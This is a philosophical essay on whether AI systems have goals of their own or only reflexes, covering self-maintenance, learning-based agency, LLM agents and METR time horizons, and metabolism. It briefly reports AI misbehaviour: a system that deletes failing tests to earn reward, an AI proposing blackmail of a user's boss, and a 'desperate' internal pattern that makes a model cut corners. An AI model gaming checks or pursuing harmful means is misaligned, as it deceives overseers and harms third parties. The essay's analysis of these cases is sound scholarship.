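A defender can say that the robots differ in whose goal they pursue, not in what they do. The self-repairing robot's activity helps explain why that robot still exists, so it has at least one goal that nobody had to give it. This is a reasonable answer for the goal of continuing to exist. But sorting shells does not help the robot continue to exist, and it is unclear how having one goal of its own could make an unrelated task its own goal too.

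The defender could require a goal to be connected with the system's survival. If the self-repairing robot burned some of the shells' contents to power its repairs, it would need shells as a bacterium needs sugar. But requiring this connection for every goal is the per-goal reading again, and it excludes the hunger striker's goal. Without the requirement, the repairs seem irrelevant to whether sorting shells is a genuine goal.

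Barandiaran and Rama take a middle position. They hold that a goal belongs to a system because it is connected to the system's other goals in an arrangement that maintains itself. The connection can be very indirect, as with the ginger ale. This would explain why a person's minor aims are the person's own, and why neither robot has the goal of sorting if sorting is the only thing it does.

### Goals that come from learning

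On a rival view, whether a system has genuine goals depends on how its states came to guide its behaviour, regardless of what keeps it running. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, develops this view for artificial systems. He agrees with the autonomy theorists, who base goals on self-maintaining organization, that an agent's activity must be able to succeed or fail by a non-arbitrary standard. A glacier, for example, changes its surroundings, but there is nothing it is supposed to do. But he thinks the standard comes from a history of learning or selection.

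He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behaviour that learning has connected to an internal state. Suppose a bird enters a certain visual state when red pellets are in view. It pecks at one and finds it good to eat. After this happens repeatedly, the visual state causes the bird to peck, and it does so because that state was correlated with the presence of red pellets. For Dretske, the bird now acts on something like a belief.

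Butlin objects that this is too easy to satisfy. AlexNet, a program from 2012, learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories by comparing its answers with the correct labels. It developed internal states that indicate pandas, for example, and that cause the output "panda" because they indicate pandas. Yet AlexNet does not seem to pursue anything. It was trained by supervised learning, in which the training data supply each correct answer and the program's answers do not affect which picture comes next.

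In reinforcement learning, a system receives only a numerical reward, and what it does affects the situation it faces next. It therefore has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward. In one common method, Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it calculates an error:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

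Here R is the reward the system has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state. The number γ makes later rewards count for less. The system then adjusts its old estimate by a fraction of the error.

Suppose a game begins in a room with a coin worth 1 point and a door worth nothing. Behind the door is a chest worth 10 points, and taking the coin or the chest ends the game. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects each estimate by half the error. In the first game, it happens to go through the door and open the chest. The error for the door is 0, but the error for the chest is 10, so the estimate for the chest rises to 5. When the system goes through the door in the second game, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1. The system will therefore come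 to prefer the door, which earns no points itself, because it leads to the chest.

Butlin calls behaviour of this kind instrumental and proposes that a system is an agent if and only if:

1. At least some of its outputs depend on its inputs, and this dependence comes from a process that involves learning.
2. Information about how its outputs affect later inputs influences this process, which works to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode.

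A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best usually fails this test, because its choices do not change the situation it faces. A program that works out the best route from a map its programmers supplied also fails, because it has learned nothing. A system that stops learning after training still passes, because its outputs result from the right kind of process.

Butlin also considers two systems that behave alike. One learns a game by reinforcement, and the other learns to copy its moves by supervised learning. He counts only the first as an agent, because only its learning was sensitive to the consequences of the moves. Critics of the whole-system reading therefore cannot object merely that it treats two identically behaving systems differently, since Butlin's view does too. The table applies both views to the cases above, assuming that the robots learned to sort by reinforcement.

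| System | If only self-maintaining systems can have goals | If goals require instrumental learning |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Can have goals | No goals |
| Hunger striker | Can have goals | Has goals |
| Patient on life support | Can have goals | Has goals |
| Undamageable planner that learned | No goals | Has goals |
| Undamageable planner with a supplied map and plan | No goals | No goals |
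| Self-repairing robot | Can have goals | Has goals |
| Robot with long-lasting parts | No goals | Has goals |
| Program that copies a learner's moves | No goals | No goals |

A bacterium adjusts its swimming but does not learn from experience which adjustments help, so it fails Butlin's test for having goals. Most autonomy theorists would regard that verdict as a mistake. Butlin develops his proposal for machine learning and says it needs testing elsewhere. He also adopts Dretske's learning requirement without fully defending it, although Daniel Dennett had asked why evolution or design could not take the place of learning.

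Another problem with basing goals on history is that an exact copy of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent. Butlin accepts this implication. Bickhard used a chance copy of a lion to object to historical theories of function, and his objection applies here too. The planner is still a difficulty for the self-maintenance condition, but anyone who finds it incredible that the swamp copy lacks goals will want an alternative to that condition that doesn't base goals on history.

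In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learners that use a model to search through possible futures may go beyond minimal agency and act for reasons.

### Agency without upkeep

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency as a profile of capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree, rather than drawing a single dividing line. The capacities are representing the world and its own options, having goals or values, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from unexpected results, and doing all this without outside control.

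Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that a sponge larva is an agent, even though it ranks low on their list of capacities. It cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and switches itself on when the floor is dusty. They contrast both with a grain of sand in a current, even if it happens to follow a similar path. The larva's behaviour helps it survive, whereas cleaning the floor does nothing to maintain the vacuum cleaner, but their list does not include self-maintenance.

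They offer an alternative to the self-maintenance condition but do not argue against it. They say the earliest living agents must have been able to secure what they needed to survive and reproduce. That makes survival part of the explanation of how agency arose, but it does not follow that agency must serve survival wherever it occurs. They also expect artificial agents to need security and resources to pursue whatever goals they have. On this view, a system may protect itself because it has goals, whereas the self-maintenance condition makes having goals depend on self-maintenance.

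### Whether failure has consequences for a machine

Barandiaran and Rama reply most directly to views of this kind. They argue that an artefact may reliably head for some end state, but its designer or user assigned that state, and its failures have no consequences for it. A robot that stops after finishing a task may simply have followed its instructions, and it would make no difference to the robot if it had recorded the task as a failure instead. When a person fails, they try something else or give up, and giving up affects what they do next.

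People do set the goals of most current AI systems, as Chai and Railton agree, but they deny that this is essential to agency. A goal that comes from outside can also become someone's own. Parents may teach a child to love music, and the child may become a musician who would carry on whatever the parents thought. So the fact that someone assigned a goal does not settle whether it is intrinsic.

The point about consequences is harder to answer. A system that learns by reinforcement does change after a failure, because the error alters its estimates and so its later choices. Chai and Railton say that setbacks and gains work as punishment and reward in this kind of learning. But if an engineer reversed the sign of the reward, so that points counted against the system, it would learn to lose as readily as it had learned to win. Every part of it would still work as well as before, whereas a bacterium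 that reversed its response to sugar would starve. In this respect the system's reward resembles the setting on a thermostat.

Butlin discusses the example of DQN, a 2015 program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level from the screen's pixels and the score. Its makers trained it separately on each game, and when it learned a new one it lost the ability to play the old one. Nothing else in the system depended on its skill at the old game. By contrast, a person who gave up music after twenty years would have to change their friendships, daily routine and picture of themselves.

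DQN does differ from a person in this way, but the difference is in how far their goals depend on one another. A future learning system that never repaired its own parts could have many goals that supported one another, so that losing one would disrupt the rest. The undamageable planner might be such a system. Barandiaran and Rama could still exclude it, because they require the network to be precarious as well as interconnected. They would then have to explain why a goal on which so much else depends would fail to be the planner's own just because the network would never decay.

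## The argument that AI systems have only reflexes

The Atari program DQN could play only one game at a time. The AI systems of 2026 can write essays, plan projects and work through many steps to find the faults in a piece of software. But they do not repair their own chips or supply their own electricity, so the self-maintenance condition denies them goals of their own, as it did DQN. From there it is a short step to the view that everything they do is reflex. The argument has four premises:

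1. A system has goals of its own only if its activity maintains its own existence.
2. Present AI systems do not maintain themselves.
3. Any goals that present AI systems have are therefore extrinsic.
4. Behaviour without intrinsic goals is reflex.

If all of these premises are true, present AI systems have only reflexes. The claim that their goals are extrinsic is supposed to follow from the self-maintenance condition and the facts about how AI systems run. The claim about reflexes is a further one, about how a system behaves rather than what keeps it in existence. The hunger striker and the undamageable planner are reasons to doubt the self-maintenance condition, but the other premises need checking even if that condition is correct.

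### What keeps a language model running

A large language model is a program that continues a text. It calculates a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains the training with the unfinished sentence "Elephants don't play". An untrained model might give the highest probability to "purple". The training program compares this with the real next word, "chess", and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of such changes, further training makes the model more likely to give answers that people rate highly.

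When a company makes a trained model available to users, the model depends on several things that it does not produce:

| What the model depends on | What this provides | Who produces or maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that determine its output | The developer's engineers and training programs |
| Chips | The calculations | Manufacturers build them, and technicians replace those that fail |
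| Power | Energy for the chips | Power companies and the data centre's electrical equipment |
| Cooling | A temperature at which the chips can work | The data centre's cooling equipment and staff |
| Scheduling | Time on a chip for each request | The operator's engineers and software |
| Input | A text to continue | Users, other programs and, in part, the model itself |

The model contributes only to its input, because each word it produces becomes part of the text it goes on to process.

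López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a test for organizational closure that can be applied to AI systems. An investigator lists the structures a system needs, records separately what comes from outside, and then interrupts one structure to see whether the system's own processes restore or replace it. If a biologist destroys some of a cell's enzymes, the cell's ribosomes can make more. When a chip fails in a data centre, by contrast, the operator's software moves the work to another chip and a technician replaces the broken one. The model's calculations play no part in the repair. Heylighen (2026) makes the same point about power and cooling in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, writing that if either failed, the AI would stop and do nothing to restore it.

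One might object that a popular model's activity helps explain why it is still running, because it earns money that pays for its electricity. This objection succeeds only against the loosest version of the condition, which requires only that a system's effects help keep it in existence. A vending machine also meets that version, since its takings pay for its repairs. Closure of constraints excludes both machines because many further processes, such as customers' decisions and payments to a power company, come between their activity and their upkeep. Regulatory control also excludes them, because neither changes what it does when its income falls.

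It is also unclear where a language model begins and ends. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that the candidates include the text it is processing, the operations that transform this text, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is calculating. None of these maintains itself. A company that includes the data centre and its staff might maintain itself, but any resulting goals would belong to the company.

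The second premise is therefore secure for ordinary language models, but it does not quite follow that their goals are extrinsic. If the self-maintenance condition is right, a language model's goals are not intrinsic, but a goal is extrinsic only if it is relative to somebody's purposes. A thermostat is a simple case because the person who set it to 20 degrees wanted 20 degrees. Heylighen describes a harder case, "reward hacking", in which a learning system finds a loophole that earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Suppose a developer rewards a system whenever software passes its tests, and the system learns to delete the tests that fail. Nobody wanted the tests deleted. One can still call the goal extrinsic because the developer chose the reward, but then an extrinsic goal is any goal that results from someone's choice of reward, whether or not they intended it.

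### The three conditions applied to ChatGPT

Barandiaran and other philosophers proposed individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity as the conditions for agency. In later work, he and Almendros apply these conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems, and find that the systems fail two of them and partly meet the third.

Language models do not meet the individuality condition because they are not the product of their own activity. Their activity does not even affect them directly, since producing an answer leaves their weights unchanged.

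Language models do not meet the normativity condition because nothing in them deteriorates if they perform badly. The error signal that shaped their weights came from a training program, and people chose what counted as an error. Barandiaran and Almendros also offer a behavioural sign of the missing norms. A chatbot often repeats an answer that has already failed, and it does not detect the mistake unprompted, though it can usually find it if a user asks it to look. This is weaker evidence than the absence of deterioration, because a system could become much better at catching its mistakes without becoming any more precarious.

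Interactional asymmetry requires a system to be the active source of its interactions with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to an object rolling downhill after a push from the user's prompt. Each word follows from the text so far according to fixed probabilities. But each new word also changes the text that determines later words, so the model partly reshapes the slope as it rolls. Programs that let the model write plans, keep notes and use tools can increase this effect. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a model used this way partly escapes its reactive nature, but they still deny that it is an agent.

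They describe the system's output as "purpose-structured" and "purpose-bound", not aimless. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan a dinner for eight guests, one of whom is a vegetarian. The answer starts with the shopping, puts the slowest dish in the oven first and includes a main course without meat. It is purpose-structured because it gets this order from the texts the model learned from, whose writers had purposes and arranged their sentences accordingly. It is purpose-bound because later training favoured answers that a person would accept as helpful, and the plan stays within those limits. In a purposeful action, by contrast, the agent's own purpose guides the action from beginning to end.

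Barandiaran and Almendros adjust their vocabulary to make room for this middle category. Machines carry out operations, which are sequences of events that someone can interpret as leading to an end state. An action is something an agent defines from within. They use "task" for anything that is an operation when a machine does it and an action when a person does it, such as adding up a bill. Similarly, they use "end state" for machines, "purpose" for humans, and words such as "goal" for both. They call a language model an automaton because it can complete long operations without help but cannot set its own norms. They add that people can give it goals in ordinary language, and that it can partly check whether its results match them.

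They also say that ChatGPT lacks the "concern or awareness for goal achievement" that turns an operation into a purposeful act. This must mean that the system regulates itself in ways that keep it from running down, not that it is conscious, because their standard example of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. On this reading, the remark restates the self-maintenance condition and gives no separate reason to think that a language model's behaviour is less flexible than a bacterium's.

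### Goals that come from users

Heylighen, a systems theorist, reaches a similar conclusion from evolution. An animal that had to eat poison to learn that it was poisonous would soon die, so natural selection has given animals internal stand-ins for the dangers and benefits they face. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can harm it. These stand-ins, which Heylighen calls "vicarious selectors" after the psychologist Donald Campbell, direct a drive towards survival and reproduction. In humans they include beliefs, feelings and social norms, which people can use to choose goals far beyond their present situation.

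Developers and users keep the AI systems they find useful and drop the rest, so these systems are under pressure to satisfy people rather than to survive by their own efforts. Maturana and Varela used the word "allopoietic" for machines that produce something other than themselves. Heylighen calls AI systems allopoietic because they produce answers, and adds the term "allotelic", from the Greek for "other" and "goal". An allotelic system can form goals, but only to serve a goal that a user has given it. It has learned preferences from human texts and ratings, but has no inherent values.

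In Heylighen's example of an allotelic system, a user who is about to lose their job asks an AI for help. The AI looks for damaging information about the user's boss and proposes using it for blackmail. Heylighen offers this as a warning about badly chosen means, but it also shows that a system can search for a way to achieve someone else's goal and find one that the person never suggested, which a reflex doesn't do.

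Heylighen also argues that a language model cannot be upset in any lasting way, whereas a person who has had a bad fright may sleep badly for a week. If the model writes "that makes me feel anxious", its weights do not change, and the conversation does not affect its answer to the next user. Deleting the conversation removes every trace of it.

A model's internal activity can still change during a conversation in ways that affect its behavior. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to assess whether AI is conscious, discusses recent research on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts. A "desperate" pattern becomes active when the current approach is failing and the situation is urgent, and it makes the model more likely to cut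 corners. A "calm" pattern supports more careful work, and an "afraid" pattern grows stronger as the apparent danger increases.

Chandaria and colleagues compare these patterns with an animal's sense of its own bodily state. Hunger grows as an animal's energy falls, and acting on it makes starvation less likely. The "desperate" pattern grows when, for example, the model's code keeps failing its tests. But the model's continued existence does not depend on those tests, and it has no internal reserve for the pattern to measure. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that the patterns have some of the functional structure of emotion without its basis in survival. They infer this from how language models run, not from an experiment. The inference is a good one, because a model that depends on outside infrastructure for everything in the table above has no upkeep of its own to track.

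The finding supports the claim that the model's goals are not intrinsic, but it counts against the claim that its behaviour is reflex, because the "desperate" pattern responds to failure and changes what the model does next. The model changes its means when it cuts corners, though that may be a bad response.

### Agents that work through long tasks

Several of these arguments rest on the premise that language models are passive. Barandiaran and Almendros say the basic model has no memory beyond the text it is given, and compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Heylighen adds that a model is inactive between inputs and that its weights do not change after training.

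As of 2026, many people use language models as agents. An agent combines a model with a program, often called a scaffold, that lets it use tools. When the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This can continue for many steps without a person writing anything.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks how well such agents handle long tasks. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled people to do the task and times them. It then fits a curve to each agent's results to find the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon should have an even chance of completing a task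 that takes a human expert two hours.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works by itself. METR says that agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its own tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The best agents can therefore sometimes complete work that would take a person a day or two, though the page is not evidence that they run for that long.

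The kind of work matters more here than the number of hours. METR's typical long task resembles repairing complicated software, where each repair uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among many people.

The claims about passivity and memory hold up unevenly against such agents:

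- A person still starts the work. In METR's tests, staff choose the task, set limits on the run and restart it if the equipment breaks down. But once the run begins, much of the agent's input consists of the results of its own commands.
- Ordinary use still leaves the weights unchanged, so the model itself learns nothing permanent. The agent as a whole can keep a record in the text and in files. Barandiaran and Almendros compare some of these records to a person's notebook or to-do list, and relying on a notebook doesn't turn what a person does into reflex.
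- The model is still inactive between inputs, but the scaffold supplies the next one as soon as a command has finished.
- It is no longer generally true that a model fails to notice a mistake until a user points it out. An error message from a tool can prompt the correction, and developers now train many models to check their own reasoning.

That last change helps explain why the horizons have grown. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. Barandiaran and Almendros had worried that small errors would build up when no person was watching. In their example, an agent that is 98 per cent accurate might mix eggshells, salt and flour and put the result in the fridge.

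Correcting errors can greatly raise an agent's chance of completing a long task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each of which goes right 98 per cent of the time, and one uncorrected error makes the whole task fail. If errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, only 1 step in 100 has an uncorrected error, and the chance of success rises to about 61 per cent. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is about 90 per cent. An agent that always responded to an error by carrying on, or by repeating the same step, would have to get almost every step right the first time to succeed reliably.

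METR's results are limited evidence of flexible behaviour. The tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can score most of them. Agents do worse on messier work. An error message from a failed test is also much easier to notice than a tactless sentence in a letter. Still, the results show that agents can adapt to failure in some settings, which is enough to test the claim about reflexes.

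### From extrinsic goals to reflexes

One can test whether a behaviour is a reflex by blocking its usual result and seeing whether the system tries anything else. If someone holds down a patient's shin during a knee-jerk test, no other movement replaces the kick.

Suppose a user asks an agent to draw a chart from a file of rainfall figures. The agent tries to use a standard drawing package, finds it missing, and tries to install it, but the machine has no internet connection. It then writes its own program to draw the bars, sees that the labels overlap, and widens the chart. The user set the goal, and the agent doesn't need a chart, but it still reached the same end by different means when the usual ones failed. If a reflex is a response that cannot do this, the agent's behaviour was not a reflex, regardless of who supplies its power.

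The knee-jerk is a reflex, but it occurs in people, whose bodies maintain themselves. Whether a system maintains itself therefore does not determine whether a particular behaviour is a reflex, because the self-maintenance condition applies to the whole system and the test for reflexes applies to individual behaviours.

A defender of the fourth premise could define "reflex" more broadly, as any behaviour that does not serve the system's own goals. The premise would then be true by definition, but the conclusion would mean only that AI systems have no intrinsic goals, which was already the previous step of the argument. It would no longer imply that AI systems are rigid or give up when their first attempt fails, as most people would take "reflex" to mean.

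A more interesting defence is that the agent's flexibility is only apparent. At each step the model applies the same calculation to the text it receives, so the same text always produces the same probabilities for the next word. The agent would then be a long chain of reflexes, one for every word.

This description may be fair for a single step, but it does not carry over to the whole run, because the text changes between steps. After the drawing package fails to load, the text includes the error message, and the model's next command adjusts for it. Each of a person's nerve cells also responds to its inputs in a regular way, but that does not make it a mere reflex when a thirsty person tries a second tap. The bacterium's receptors and enzymes follow fixed chemical rules too, so if fixed steps always added up to a reflex, its swimming would be a reflex even though it maintains itself.

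The persistence depends on both the model and the scaffold, which is a reason to treat them together as the system that behaves. One could attribute it to the scaffold alone, since the scaffold keeps restarting the model. Without the scaffold, a model could propose another way to draw the chart but could not carry it out. But a scaffold that restarted a model with one fixed response would only repeat the same failed command.

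### What theorists say about extrinsic goals

Most theorists who deny that AI systems have intrinsic goals still allow that these systems can do more than react by reflex. Barandiaran and Almendros come closest to denying this when they call ChatGPT "fundamentally reactive". Almost at once, though, they add that recursion and the right extensions let such systems partly escape their reactivity, and they would not need their middle category if every operation were a reflex. Heylighen's allotelic systems can devise their own subgoals in pursuit of a user's goal. Jonas distinguishes serving a purpose from having one, and Bich adopts this distinction, which leaves open how flexibly a machine can serve a purpose.

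Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, set out a scale. They look for a loop with two parts, in which the system compresses the details of its own state into a few summary variables, and those variables then limit what the details can do next. A rolling stone has neither part. The arms of a Watt governor control the steam valve, but the governor does not compress anything. A Braitenberg vehicle, a small robot with its sensors wired directly to its wheels, can appear to hunt or flee, but Horibe and Suzuki place this apparent purpose only in the observer's description.

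Language models have both parts of the loop, and Horibe and Suzuki call them "advanced regulators". They say these models are not agents, because designers chose the objective that shaped the loop. They argue that a bacterium's loop is organized around keeping the bacterium's own metabolism going. They rank humans highest because humans also make long-term commitments and tell stories about themselves. On this scale, a language model's goals are extrinsic, but its organization has more in common with a bacterium's than with that of a robot whose sensors drive its wheels directly.

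A single scale can still mislead, because it suggests that a bacterium surpasses a language model in every respect. López-Díaz and Gershenson instead use a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. They separate autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and the ability to create new kinds of possibility for oneself. They place machines with externally assigned goals on a side branch rather than at a lower level. They expect that a conventional machine may score high on task skill and low on producing its own organization, while a cell may score high on maintaining itself and lower on creating new possibilities for action.

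They reserve "agency" for systems that produce and maintain the structures they use to sense, predict and act, as opposed to systems that only regulate variables someone else has specified. The agent that drew the rainfall chart doesn't meet this standard, because engineers supplied its tools and weights. But a system that doesn't produce its own tools can still vary its response, as a carpenter with borrowed tools can try a screw when a nail bends.

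### Two classes or four

The argument about reflexes uses a two-way classification, in which a system either has goals of its own or has only reflexes. Asking separately about the system and the behaviour gives four classes:

| Example | Does the system maintain itself? | Does the behaviour vary its means after failure? | Two-way classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty person looking for water | Yes | Yes | Own goal |
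| Knee-jerk | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Lamp that lights when someone walks past | No | No | Reflex |
| Agent drawing a chart | No | Yes | Reflex |

The two-way classification groups the agent with the lamp, which would make it a poor guide for predicting their behavior. If the bulb burns out, the lamp's sensor will keep closing the switch every time someone passes. When the drawing package was removed from the agent's computer, the agent drew the chart a different way. A person who wanted to stop the agent from finishing a task would have to consider what other routes it could take, as they would with a determined human opponent. Knowing that the goal came from a user would not help.

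The knee-jerk has no clear place in the two-way classification. The patient has goals, but the kick is not an attempt to reach any of them, so the patient belongs under "own goal" and the kick under "reflex". The classification works only for examples in which the system and its behavior belong in the same category, such as the thirsty person and the lamp.

The four classes are also coarse, because systems can vary their means to different degrees. A thermostat connected to both a heater and a cooler has two means, both of which its designer chose, and it can do nothing if both machines fail. It belongs in the same class as the agent, even though the agent can try means that nobody listed for it in advance. A finer classification would have to record how wide a system's range of means is.

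An agent's behaviour may also fall into different classes on different occasions. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated failure does not prove that it made the same attempt each time. But an agent can recover well from a missing package and still get stuck repeating a useless correction elsewhere, and it would be fair to call the second behaviour reflex-like. People also have reflexes alongside more flexible behaviour. Someone who can search a whole house for their glasses still blinks when something comes close to their eyes.

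## Whether self-maintenance requires metabolism

A human body keeps rebuilding itself, while a typical AI agent does nothing to maintain the hardware it runs on. This difference may only reflect current engineering. But if self-maintenance requires metabolism, and only living chemistry can provide metabolism, no computer could ever meet the self-maintenance condition. Some theorists go further and argue that no algorithm could have the kind of organizational closure found in organisms.

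### Three senses of metabolism

In *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, Boden (1998) distinguishes three senses of "metabolism" to ask whether creatures inside a computer could be alive. In the weakest sense, a thing metabolizes if it needs energy to exist and to keep existing. A candle flame meets this condition, and so does a virtual creature, which disappears when its computer is unplugged.

Metabolism in a stronger sense requires an individual to have its own supply of energy to use for what it does. Grey Walter's "tortoises" of about 1950, Elmer and Elsie, crawled around the floor on battery power and stopped from time to time to recharge. Many computer simulations give each animal an energy level that rises when it eats and falls when it fights. Boden does not count these simulated animals as metabolizing in this sense, because their energy levels are only numbers that represent energy.

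Somebody else built the tortoises' bodies. In the strongest sense of metabolism, the one biologists normally use, an organism also spends energy on building and repairing its own body. It has to keep doing this because its parts tend towards disorder. Food is not always available, so being able to store energy is a great advantage. Cells use energy from outside to make a few molecules, such as ATP, that can power many reactions. They also store surplus energy, release it when they need it, and get rid of waste. Boden concludes that metabolism in this sense requires a complex set of interlocking chemical processes.

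The versions of the self-maintenance condition need different amounts of this:

| Version | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Bare self-maintenance | Dependence on energy, and activity that helps to keep the supply going |
| Recursive self-maintenance | The same, with the ability to switch activities as conditions change |
| Autopoiesis or closure of constraints | Production and repair of the system's own parts |
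| Either of these with regulation | Production and repair that the system adjusts to its needs, for which stored energy is useful |

A robot tortoise that goes to its charger whenever its battery runs low seems to have recursive self-maintenance, but recharging maintains its activity and not its body. Its wheels and motor are not far from equilibrium, so if the battery runs flat, the tortoise can sit on a shelf for years until someone recharges it, whereas a bacterium without energy falls apart. If continued activity is enough for recursive self-maintenance, robots that budget their energy can meet the condition. Theories based on precariousness also require upkeep of the body.

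Frozen spores are a difficult case for the strongest sense. Boden allows that their metabolism might stop completely, provided it can start again. Maturana and Varela allow no interruption, because they hold that a living system dies when it loses its autopoiesis. If a spore's chemistry really stops in the ice, they would have to say that the spore dies and later comes back to life. Boden's view is easier to accept, and it means that a machine is not disqualified just because it can survive a pause.

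### Whether another material would do

Neither of the main definitions of closure specifies a material. Maturana and Varela define autopoiesis by relations among processes, and Montévil and Mossio define closure by constraints that maintain one another. By these definitions, a set of metal parts that made and repaired one another could be closed. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, trace this emphasis on organization partly to Rosen's teacher Nicolas Rashevsky, who in 1954 advised biologists to "keep the organization and throw away matter".

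Boden argues that an organism has to synthesize new molecules because it cannot create matter from nothing. This shows that a self-maintaining system must make its parts out of something else, but a machine that smelted ore and cast its own gears would do that too. A better practical reason to expect chemistry is that molecules in a cell drift until they meet others of a matching shape, so they can assemble without anything to put them in place. A gear needs another machine to fit it, and that machine also needs upkeep. Boden reports that Eric Drexler, who compared biological with mechanical systems in 1989, expected even an alien biochemistry to rely on drifting and matching shapes. She does not insist on carbon, although it may be the only element that forms enough stable and complex molecules.

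Precariousness also limits the choice of material, since a theory that requires it needs materials that run down, though not any particular one.

### A cell inside a computer

Several programs depict cells or animals that maintain themselves. In 1977 Milan Zeleny developed the 1974 lattice model into a family of simulated cells governed by about twenty rules. By changing the number and properties of the catalysts, he varied the membranes and made the activity inside them rise and fall rhythmically. *Creatures*, a computer game from 1996, has furry animals called norns with 255 virtual chemicals and a rough model of glucose metabolism. Its main designer, Steve Grand, considered norns primitive forms of life, and some players mourned when one died.

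Boden uses "strong A-Life" for the view that purely virtual creatures could really be alive. Its supporters include Christopher Langton, who helped found the study of artificial life, and the botanist Tom Ray. In Ray's program Tierra, the creatures are strings of code that copy themselves and compete for space in the computer's memory. As they evolved, some lost their own copying instructions and used those of other strings. This made them shorter, so more of them could fit in the memory.

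Supporters of strong A-Life point out that computers are physical and need energy, so the creatures have a material basis. They add that the marks of life, such as self-organization and reproduction, are abstract and could occur in any medium. Boden replies that metabolism is also a mark of life and is not abstract in this way. There is no actual glucose in *Creatures*. Maturana, Varela and Zeleny did not regard the simulated cell as alive either, because its autopoiesis does not take place in physical space.

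When the simulated cell's membrane breaks, the computer changes some values in its memory, and when a loose link fills the gap, it changes them again. The memory itself does not break or heal. If Zeleny had left out the repair rule, the membrane would have disappeared from the simulation, but the computer would have worked as well as before. The simulated catalyst does not make anything physical either, because the processor produces each new link by applying a rule. In terms of closure of constraints, the processor and the stored program constrain the physical process, and the simulated cell maintains neither of them. It is therefore more accurate to say that the computer maintains a changing description of a cell.

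But some things that happen in a computer are more than descriptions. A simulated calculator really adds, unlike simulated rain, which wets nothing. Ray's strings also really copy themselves, and their own instructions guide the processor, so they have a better claim to self-maintenance than Zeleny's cell. However, they do not build or repair the processor or the memory. In this they resemble viruses, which rely on a cell's machinery to make new copies.

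Tierra's rules apply only while the hardware works, whereas the laws of physics need no maintenance. This difference weakens a reply that a supporter could make, which is that the rules are like laws of physics for the strings, and no organism maintains the laws of physics. The strings keep a pattern going on a machine that people look after. That may be enough for someone who requires only a self-maintaining pattern, but it is not enough on a theory based on precariousness, because any dangers the rules create for the strings do not threaten the hardware that carries them.

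### Rosen's argument against computation

Even if no simulated cell is alive, a computer might still simulate every aspect of a living one. Rosen denied this in *Life Itself*. He argued that closure to efficient causation has no computable model, meaning no model that a Turing machine could run. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules.

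Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, set out Rosen's reasoning in equations. An organism's metabolism, f, turns materials A into products B. Here f stands for the enzymes and anything else that brings the change about. Enzymes wear out, so the organism needs a repair function, Φ, that makes f from B. Something must then produce Φ as well, and whatever produces Φ will need a producer of its own, apparently without end. Rosen stopped the regress by giving this job to B, which the metabolism already makes:

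B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = B(f)

The system now produces all three of its efficient causes, but each depends on the others. Rosen concluded that no algorithm could capture this circular dependence.

Mossio and colleagues accept part of this conclusion. The only efficient cause in a Turing machine is its reading head, and no existing computer produces its own head by computing. A computer therefore cannot have the same causal structure as an organism, which Rosen required of a model. A simulation does not need the same causal structure, because it can represent the enzymes as data. Mossio and colleagues argue that a computer can simulate closure in this weaker sense.

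They use the lambda calculus, a formal language Alonzo Church developed in the 1930s that can express everything a Turing machine can compute. The same expression can act as a function, an input or a result, so B can be both the product of f and the function that makes Φ. The language also allows things to be defined in terms of themselves. For any function M, we can find an f such that f = M(f). Let W be the function that takes any x and returns M(x(x)). Then W(W) = M(W(W)), so f = W(W) is a solution.

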